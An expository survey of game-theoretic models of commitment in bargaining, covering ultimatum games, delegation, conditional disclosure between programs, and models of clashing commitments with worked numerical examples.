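Suppose firms in A's industry have found that negotiators on a flat salary settle too early, so they pay a bonus for deals of at least $7 out of $10 and dismiss negotiators who settle for less. B has never seen A's contract but knows how the industry pays its staff, and can infer that A's negotiator would rather walk away than take $6. A would have written the same contract even if it had no effect on B, so the demand is natural, and a responder that refuses only demands made to influence it would concede.

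In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe situations in which delegation is useful as a commitment even though nobody can observe it and the players could have played for themselves. They find that the benefit depends on the chance that the delegation is observed, whether the game may be repeated, and whether the player gives the delegate incentives or instructions.

In a simple ultimatum game, instructions to a delegate can matter. Before any offer arrives, the second player gives the delegate a minimum to accept, which nobody can change afterwards. The proposer knows there is a delegate but doesn't know the minimum. If the proposer expects a minimum of $5, it offers $5, and the second player loses nothing by having set that minimum. The same is true of every other minimum from $1 to $9. Without a delegate, only the offer of $1 would survive subgame perfection, because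 the second player could reconsider after seeing the offer.

A secret minimum makes a better offer possible but not likely. Whatever the proposer offers, the second player never earns less with an instruction to accept anything than with a higher minimum. Suppose instead that the proposer has a one in three chance of learning the minimum before making the offer. The second player can then set it at $9 and collect $9 a third of the time, which guarantees an average of at least $3. This rules out an equilibrium in which the second player gets only $1.

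People do not seem to assume that a delegate with a secret contract will bargain hard. Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001) reports an ultimatum game experiment in which second players received less when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not observe, because proposers thought delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. Proposers who used a delegate gained, although not by using the delegate as a commitment device. Delegation can therefore change a bargain for reasons unrelated to commitment.

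Even visible commitments may be less aggressive than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let second players commit credibly to a demand before an ultimatum game. This gave them the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game, yet they committed to less aggressive demands than proposers usually make.

### Whether obstinacy spreads

An inherited insistence on $9 spreads if enough people concede to it. Whether they do depends partly on whether they can see the trait.

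Suppose people meet in random pairs to divide $10. Flexible people split evenly with one another, but they take $1 when they know that their partner will accept nothing under $9. If others can see this obstinacy, the first few obstinate people get $9 in nearly every meeting, and the trait spreads.

Visible obstinacy stops spreading when obstinate people meet each other so often that they earn no more than flexible people. If a share *s* of the population is obstinate, obstinate people average 9(1 − *s*) dollars and flexible people average 5(1 − *s*) + *s*. The two are equal when *s* is 80%, and everyone then averages $1.80. The trait made its first holders rich, but its spread has cut the population's average income by almost two thirds, from $5.

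If nobody can see the trait, a flexible person asks for $5 as usual and the obstinate person gets nothing, so the trait dies out. If partners recognise it with probability *v*, a rare obstinate person earns $9*v* on average, so the trait spreads only if *v* is above 5/9. A temperament that shows in someone's face can commit them to a demand in the same way as a contract that the rival can read.

Demands can still be unfair when commitments are invisible. In a population where eight people in nine always ask for $9 and the rest always ask for $1, both kinds average $1, while a newcomer who asks for $5 averages only 56 cents. When nobody can see anyone else's type, a trait can survive only if its demand does as well as any other against what people already ask for. A lone $9 demand therefore fails among people who split evenly, but a bad custom can persist once most people follow it.

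People might instead be born insisting on $5. If almost everyone is, someone who insists on $9 gets nothing from them, whether or not they can see the commitment. Flexible people also earn $5 in this population, but they get $1 when they meet someone who insists on $9, while people who insist on $5 get nothing. If flexible people grow to more than five ninths of the population, visibly insisting on $9 becomes profitable again.

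*Loss of Commitment?*, by Karl Schlag and Jörg Oechsler, applies evolutionary and learning models to Bagwell's noisy example. Only one of the processes they compare, in which players gradually switch to the current best response, always leads to the outcome the leader wants. All the others can lead to the outcome without a first-mover advantage, and in typical cases they lead only to that outcome, even as the noise vanishes.

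One reason may be that followers have little to lose by ignoring reports when nearly every leader expands. If more followers start to cut back whatever the reports say, leaders gain by not expanding. The students in Huck and Müller's experiment moved in the opposite direction, but they played for at most ten rounds, and the models describe long-run behavior.

### Revealing information on conditions

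A player that wants to prove it is bound may have to reveal more than the commitment. A buyer that opens its accounts to prove a spending limit may also reveal how badly it needs the purchase, and an AI that publishes its code may reveal every concession it would make.

Economists have long known that private information tends to come out when people can prove it. If armies can prove their strength, one that offers no proof looks weak, so all but the weakest have a reason to prove theirs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this reasoning fails because the proof would also reveal something dangerous.

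Two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack by surprise. Without an inspection, country 1 has only an even chance of guessing where the weak point is, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

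To see how this leads to war, suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, so it expects to gain 60 or 20 from a war and will accept nothing less. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and fights for an expected 20 when country 2 is strong, which averages 68. It therefore offers 20, accepting a 20% chance of a war that would leave the two sides with an expected total of 80 instead of 100.

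A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength. But if it would lose 15 from the surprise attack, admitting the inspectors and then receiving an offer of 60 would leave it with 45, less than it expects from fighting. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a device, such as a computer program, that makes its actions and disclosures depend on the other side's device. Country 2's program could admit the inspectors only if country 1's program commits country 1 not to attack the weak point, and to offer 70 if country 2's army proves strong and 20 if it proves weak. When country 2 is strong, it gets 70 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 30 instead of 20. Both countries get the same as before when country 2 is weak.

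They prove more generally that conditional devices can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium, provided each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. If all the players submit the agreed devices, they share their information and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others share information among themselves, keep it from the deviator, and punish the deviation.

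The secrecy is necessary because a deviator who knew the others' private information might escape or exploit the punishment. Earlier work by Peters and Szentes used devices that disclose private information unconditionally. Di Giovanni and Clifton point out that these devices leave the punishing player open to exploitation, and so support fewer outcomes.

The simplest device cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if their code differs. Di Giovanni and Clifton also construct programs that avoid this problem and still reach a decision instead of analysing each other forever. They present the theory as an upper limit on how well very transparent agents could cooperate, and acknowledge that the systems of the time lacked such abilities.

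The theorem does not specify which outcome the players should aim for. When country 2 is strong, any division that gives it between 60 and 80 leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would. Country 2 could write a program that opens its borders only in return for 80, and country 1 could write one that never offers more than 60. These inflexible demands would be incompatible, so no inspection would take place.

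In the $10 game, a responder benefits from showing its program if doing so would lead the proposer to make a better offer. If B follows the acceptance rule and A reads B's program before making a demand, A asks for an even split. If B's program accepts anything, B should keep it hidden, because a proposer who couldn't read it might offer more than $1 out of caution. Even a firm policy can be risky to reveal to a rival that has not yet committed itself, because Soto's self-binder, which punishes B for holding the wrong benchmark, first has to find out what the benchmark is. B could show its program only to rivals whose own programs rule out this kind of punishment, if it can check that they do.

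Agents can also commit without revealing so much. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that disclosing strategies or source code may be impractical. In their scheme, each agent proposes only its own next action, sees the other proposals, then decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding if every agent commits; otherwise, the agents choose freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and no agent has to show how it would behave in any other situation. The scheme helps less when the agents want different agreements. If A proposes to take $9 and B proposes to take $5, at least one of them will decline to commit, and they still have to decide who gives way.

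## What happens when both sides bind themselves

Schelling recognised that most real commitments are uncertain, and that two of them may clash. Each bargainer who tries to bind itself is therefore taking a gamble. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled bargaining in which both sides can try this, with results that range from frequent conflict to an immediate even split, depending on how a commitment can fail.

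### A gamble that both sides take

Suppose A and B are about to divide $10, and each can first try to bind itself to demanding all of it. They decide at the same time whether to try. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other, and a party whose attempt fails remains flexible. Two flexible parties split the money evenly. A flexible party concedes everything to a bound one, and two bound parties get nothing.

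If B doesn't try, A gets $5 by not trying either. If A tries, it gets $10 with probability *q* and $5 otherwise, an average of 5(1 + *q*). If B does try, A averages 5(1 − *q*) by not trying, because it gets $5 when B's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds. If both try, A gets $10 when only its own attempt succeeds and $5 when both fail:

10*q*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *q*)² = 5(1 − *q*²).

Trying therefore adds 5*q* to A's average when B does not try, and 5*q*(1 − *q*) when B does. Both amounts are positive whenever *q* is between 0 and 1, so A should try whether or not it expects B to. B should try for the same reason. The table gives their average earnings when *q* is 0.5, with A's first.

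| | B tries | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | $3.75, $3.75 | $7.50, $2.50 |
| **A does not try** | $2.50, $7.50 | $5, $5 |

The talks fail when both sides' attempts to commit succeed, which happens with probability *q*². If each attempt succeeds half the time, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and each side expects 37.5% of the money instead of half. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more reliable commitment devices make it worse. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the talks fail 81% of the time, and each side expects only 9.5% of the money.

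The example assumes that a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a modest one, that a greedy demand carries no penalty if the attempt to commit to it fails, and that the two sides never meet again. Most of the models below change at least one of these assumptions.

### When only the bargainer knows what backing down would cost

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's tactic. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns its penalty for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. With probability *q*, the penalty exceeds the whole sum at stake, so that side cannot gain by backing down. Otherwise, there is no penalty.

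*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a slightly simpler version. If both sides back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left. There is always an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

To see why, suppose both sides plan to ask for $5, and *q* is one quarter. A considers asking for $6 instead. If B is free to back down, it does, because holding out for $5 would leave it with nothing against an A that is stuck. A's prospects are then as follows:

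- If A is stuck, it gets $6 three quarters of the time and nothing when B is stuck too, an average of $4.50.
- If A is free, it backs down and gets $5 from a stuck B or $5.50 from a free one, an average of about $5.38.

A expects about $5.16, so the even split is not an equilibrium. A can gain still more by asking for up to $7. Above that, a free B may do better to hold out. In general, the most that A can add to its $5 in this way is 5*q*(1 − 2*q) dollars, which is positive only if *q* is below one half. When *q* is above one half, the risk that both sides are stuck outweighs the gain, and an even split can be an equilibrium, but so can conflict.

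### When both sides know the cost

A bargainer who announces a demand may lose more the further they retreat from it. A union leader who promised $2 an hour might keep the job after settling for $1.95 but not after settling for $1.60. The chapter *Commitment Tactics* in *Bargaining Theory with Applications* (1999) calls such commitments partial, because the bargainer can revoke them but loses something by doing so.

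*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model of this case. Each side pays a penalty if it accepts less than it demanded, and both know the penalties from the start. If their demands are incompatible, they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, calculated from what each would have left after paying its penalty. In the only equilibrium, the demands are compatible and neither side pays a penalty. The side whose penalty rises more steeply with the size of its concession gets the larger share.

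If A loses *k*ᴀ dollars for each dollar it concedes and B loses *k*ʙ, and both value money in proportion to its amount, A's share works out at

(1 + *k*ᴀ)/(2 + *k*ᴀ + *k*ʙ).

With no penalties, A and B split the $10 evenly. If A would lose an extra dollar for every dollar it conceded and B would lose nothing, A gets $6.67. The compromise has to give A more because conceding leaves A with so little. But A doesn't ask for $9, since it would pay a penalty on the part it didn't get. If both face the same penalty, each gets $5 again.

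In this model, then, the union gets a better wage by giving its leaders more to lose from backing down, and there is no strike. Chlaß and Miettinen observe that when both sides know what each would lose by backing down and choose for themselves whether to do so, commitment can change who gets what, but the two sides typically still reach a deal.

### When commitments are irrevocable but may fail

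*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) returns to commitments that nobody can revoke and adds a small fee for making one. In each of the two equilibria where neither side randomises, one party gets everything. The only symmetric equilibrium leads to disagreement with high probability.

Suppose again that two flexible parties split $10 evenly, and that binding oneself costs 10 cents. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side binds itself to the whole sum 98% of the time, so the talks fail 96% of the time. Either choice earns 10 cents on average. A flexible side gets $5 in the 2% of cases where its rival is also flexible, while a bound side gets $10 in those cases but always pays the fee.

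Neither side has a reason to demand less than the full $10, an argument that *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) retraces. Nobody would pay a fee to demand $5 or less, because a flexible party already gets that much from another flexible one. So any rival that has bound itself wants more than $5, and demands for $7 and $10 would both clash with it. Against a flexible rival, the demand for $10 earns more.

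In 2008 Ellingsen and Miettinen allowed attempts to fail, as in the opening example, and the one-sided outcomes disappeared. When commitments are certain to hold, a party that expects its rival to bind itself saves the fee by staying flexible. If the rival's attempt succeeds only 90% of the time, trying as well is worth 5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 45 cents, which is more than the 10-cent fee. Both sides therefore try to commit to demanding everything, and Dutta reports that this always makes disagreement possible.

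The size of the demand might matter more if it affected what happens after a commitment fails. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, objects that Crawford's model and Ellingsen and Miettinen's both fix in advance what two parties get if they compromise. In Tatur's model, commitments rarely hold, and neither side can see whether the other's has held. If both back down, they settle somewhere between their demands.

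A party that isn't bound can compromise or insist on its own figure. Insisting gains it half the gap between the two positions if the other side backs down, but loses the whole deal if the other side is bound. Compromise is better as long as the gap is small, so each side raises its demand only to the point where an unbound opponent would still compromise. If each side's attempt to bind itself has a 2% chance of holding, both ask for $5.10 out of $10. They almost always settle on an even split, and one negotiation in 2,500 fails.

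As commitments become weaker still, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. But a side whose commitments rarely hold can still benefit from them if the other side's hold even less often. If A's attempts are three times as likely to hold as B's, A gets about $7.50, however small both probabilities are.

Tatur's example is the Greek debt negotiation of 2015. In May, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, assured the public that his government would not back down on pensions or labour rules. In July he accepted an €86 billion rescue on terms that crossed almost all of his red lines. Tatur suggests that leaders make such pledges, even though most observers doubt them, because the pledges affect the terms of the later compromise.

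### Commitments that expire

A commitment may last for only one round of bargaining, as when a delegate has instructions for a single meeting. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) study two parties who take turns proposing a division. Before each proposal, both can bind themselves to a minimum share for that round, at a small cost that rises with the share. If they fail to agree, the commitments lapse and they choose new ones.

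The proposer gains nothing by binding itself, since it can see the responder's minimum before making an offer. The responder therefore sets the highest minimum that leaves the proposer as well off as waiting for the next round. Suppose a deal in the next round is worth only a fraction δ of the same deal now. If the proposer's share of the money is *v*, waiting would make it the responder, with a share of 1 − *v*, so

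*v* = δ(1 − *v*), which gives *v* = δ/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets $4.74 and the responder gets $5.26. They agree immediately, and the division approaches an even split as they become more patient. In the standard model without commitments, these shares are reversed. The ability to commit helps the responder at the proposer's expense, but only because the order of moves gives one of them a use for it.

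Chlaß and Miettinen tested a one-round version with €12. If the talks failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When both could bind themselves, the theory predicted that only the responder would, and would demand €10. Instead, proposers also bound themselves, and both sides mostly committed to demanding about half. By the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal, whereas pairs playing the ordinary ultimatum game still lost money to rejected offers.

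Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these choices. The result is encouraging for people who share a sense of fairness, but we can learn less from it about the double gamble, because every commitment in the experiment was certain to hold.

Conflict returns if commitments last longer. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), a commitment holds until it expires at a random time, and an uncommitted party can make a new one. Both sides start by committing to incompatible offers, and they agree only when one of the commitments expires. The faster commitments expire, the more equal the terms.

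Even short commitments can cause delay when more than two parties must all agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargaining in which each party can try to bind itself for one round, but the attempt may fail. For example, a country's commitment in climate talks might fail because new evidence overturns the figures behind it. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows.

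If the rules allow a deal that leaves out even one party, every equilibrium is efficient. A party that binds itself to a high demand then risks being left out, so the parties compete to be included. This remedy is not available in two-party bargaining, because both parties must agree.

### When a harsh demand strengthens the rival

In the opening example, B can give in to a demand for everything as easily as to a modest one. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) drops this assumption. In the model, each side faces a penalty that rises with the size of its concession, so an aggressive demand increases the rival's penalty for giving way.

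Dutta's earlier one-round model shows how this works. Suppose two sides are splitting $10. Each loses an extra dollar for every dollar it concedes, and both get nothing if neither gives way. B has asked for $5. If A asks for $6, B can accept $4, pay a $1 penalty and come out $3 ahead. If A asks for $9, B would receive $1 and pay a $4 penalty, so B prefers no deal. A's demand has in effect committed B to $5. A can see this, so it has to back down. It accepts $5 and pays a $4 penalty, which leaves it with $1.

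A division of $9 and $1 can't last, even if both sides start out asking for those amounts, because B can raise its demand to $5. Giving way would then cost B $4 in penalties and get it only $1, so B is certain to hold firm. A would still be $1 ahead after backing down, so A concedes. Dutta shows that the only stable divisions with these penalties give each side between $3.33 and $6.67. If both sides lose $9 for every dollar conceded, the range narrows to between $4.74 and $5.26.

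As the penalties for retreating become very large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on the ratio of the two sides' penalties. If A's penalty is twice B's, A gets two thirds. This agrees with Muthoo's finding that steeper penalties bring a larger share, but here the mechanism also penalizes overreaching.

In the 2023 model, the two sides make new demands whenever neither gives way. Dutta finds that they agree at once if they always abandon a plan when both prefer another, as familiar bargaining partners might. When penalties are very large, there is again a single division, which now also depends on the parties' patience. It matches a rule proposed by the economist Ehud Kalai, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio and is different from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Without the assumption that the parties abandon such plans, there are some equilibria in which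 they start with extreme demands, soften them over time and agree only after a delay.

Uncertainty about the penalties for backing down need not bring conflict back. In Dutta's 2011 paper, the two sides might learn how much each would lose by retreating only after they have made their demands, when public opinion becomes clear. The Indian government and the anti-corruption campaigner Anna Hazare made incompatible demands before either knew whom the public would support. The public sided with Hazare, and the government backed down.

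Conflict is always possible if the penalties for backing down can only be zero or prohibitive, but it often disappears if they can take any value in between and each side observes them with slight error. The two sides always reach agreement if they face the same unknown penalty, or if their penalties are independent and high ones are common enough. A higher demand makes the rival less likely to give way, so each side has a reason to ask for less. Dutta attributes the difference from Ellingsen and Miettinen's results to their assumption that a commitment's chance of success is fixed in advance, whatever the demand.

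### When today's deal becomes tomorrow's starting point

Pei considers two parties who divide a new sum of money in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to bind itself for that period. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's money, but the last division remains the precedent.

If precedents didn't depend on what the parties did, each period would be like a single meeting, and nobody would ever commit to anything short of the whole sum. When they do, a concession is much more expensive. Suppose B has been getting $5 a year and would get nothing in later years after giving way once. If each year's money is worth 95% of the previous year's, B's later income is worth $95 today, so B would much rather lose this year's $5 in a clash than give way.

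This makes a commitment to half useful as a defence. If both sides always made it, either could avoid the cost of committing by staying flexible. But if one side were often flexible, the other would be tempted to demand everything and set a new precedent. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, each side therefore randomises between demanding everything, demanding half and staying flexible. As the parties become more patient and the cost of commitment falls, they demand half in almost every period.

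The parties can keep this going without threatening each other with long, wasteful feuds. Even after an unequal deal, they waste almost nothing from then on. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist. In other equilibria, a very unequal precedent leads both sides to demand everything and destroy most of the money.

### What decides between conflict and a fair division

| Model | What makes a commitment hold or fail | Outcome |
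|---|---|---|
| Crawford | A private cost, either zero or prohibitive | Conflict possible, and unavoidable if *q* is below one half |
| Muthoo | A known penalty that rises with the concession | Agreement, with more for the side facing the steeper penalty |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007 | Certain to hold, for a small fee | One side takes everything, or frequent conflict |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008 | A fixed chance of success | Conflict with probability *q*² |
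| Tatur | A very small chance of success, unseen by the rival | Nearly always a compromise |
| Miettinen and Perea | Certain to hold, for one round | Immediate agreement, near even if both are patient |
| Dutta, 2023 | A known penalty that rises with the concession, with new demands each round | Immediate agreement, or a limited delay |
| Pei | Certain to hold for one period, but deals set precedents | Even division possible in almost every period |

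Greater certainty that commitments will hold has no consistent effect on conflict. In the opening example it makes conflict more likely, but in Crawford's model an even split becomes possible only once commitments are fairly likely to hold. In Tatur's model, nearly worthless commitments cause almost no conflict. Whether a bargainer loses by overreaching matters more. An excessive demand leaves the bargainer with a penalty in Muthoo's and Dutta's models, and leads the rival to insist in Tatur's.

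A fee for committing makes it pointless to commit to a moderate demand in a single meeting, because a flexible party could get as much without paying the fee. A penalty for retreating instead gives each side a reason to choose a demand it won't have to abandon.

Meeting again helps only under some conditions. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the parties can start afresh after a failed round, but in *Tough negotiations* commitments last longer, so the clash continues into later rounds. In Pei's model, lasting precedents make both sides unwilling to accept a bad deal even once.

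### How the results bear on the three views

Two results support Schelling's view. Muthoo finds that a bargainer who would lose more by backing down gets a larger share, and Tatur finds that a bargainer gains from having the more credible commitment. The one-sided equilibria in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2007 model also resemble Schelling's examples, but the model doesn't determine which side wins.

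When both parties can bind themselves equally well, the results mostly support the view that neither has a built-in advantage. Their attempts tend to cancel out, as in Muthoo's and Tatur's models, or to leave both worse off, as in the opening example. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the responder has an advantage, but it comes from the order of moves and almost vanishes when the parties are patient.

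Support for refusing a rival that has bound itself is less direct. Dutta's B turns down a demand for $9 because conceding would cost it more than the deal is worth. Pei's players protect themselves by insisting on half, and they refuse smaller shares because they have already bound themselves. Players in these models can commit to a minimum share, but they cannot decide in advance to refuse a rival because it has bound itself. When they are free to choose, they pick whichever response leaves them best off.

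Suppose we add a refusal policy to the opening example, so that a flexible party concedes to a bound one with probability *p* instead of always. If B does not try to bind itself, trying changes A's average payoff by 10*q*(*p* − ½) dollars. If B does try, the change is 10*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − ½). Both changes are negative when *p* is below one half, so each side should now stay flexible whatever the other does, and each gets $5. The responder loses nothing by refusing a demand for all $10, since conceding would also leave it with nothing.

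But the policy may fail like any other commitment. If a responder resolves to refuse but sometimes concedes, it must refuse more than half the time to deter a demand for everything.
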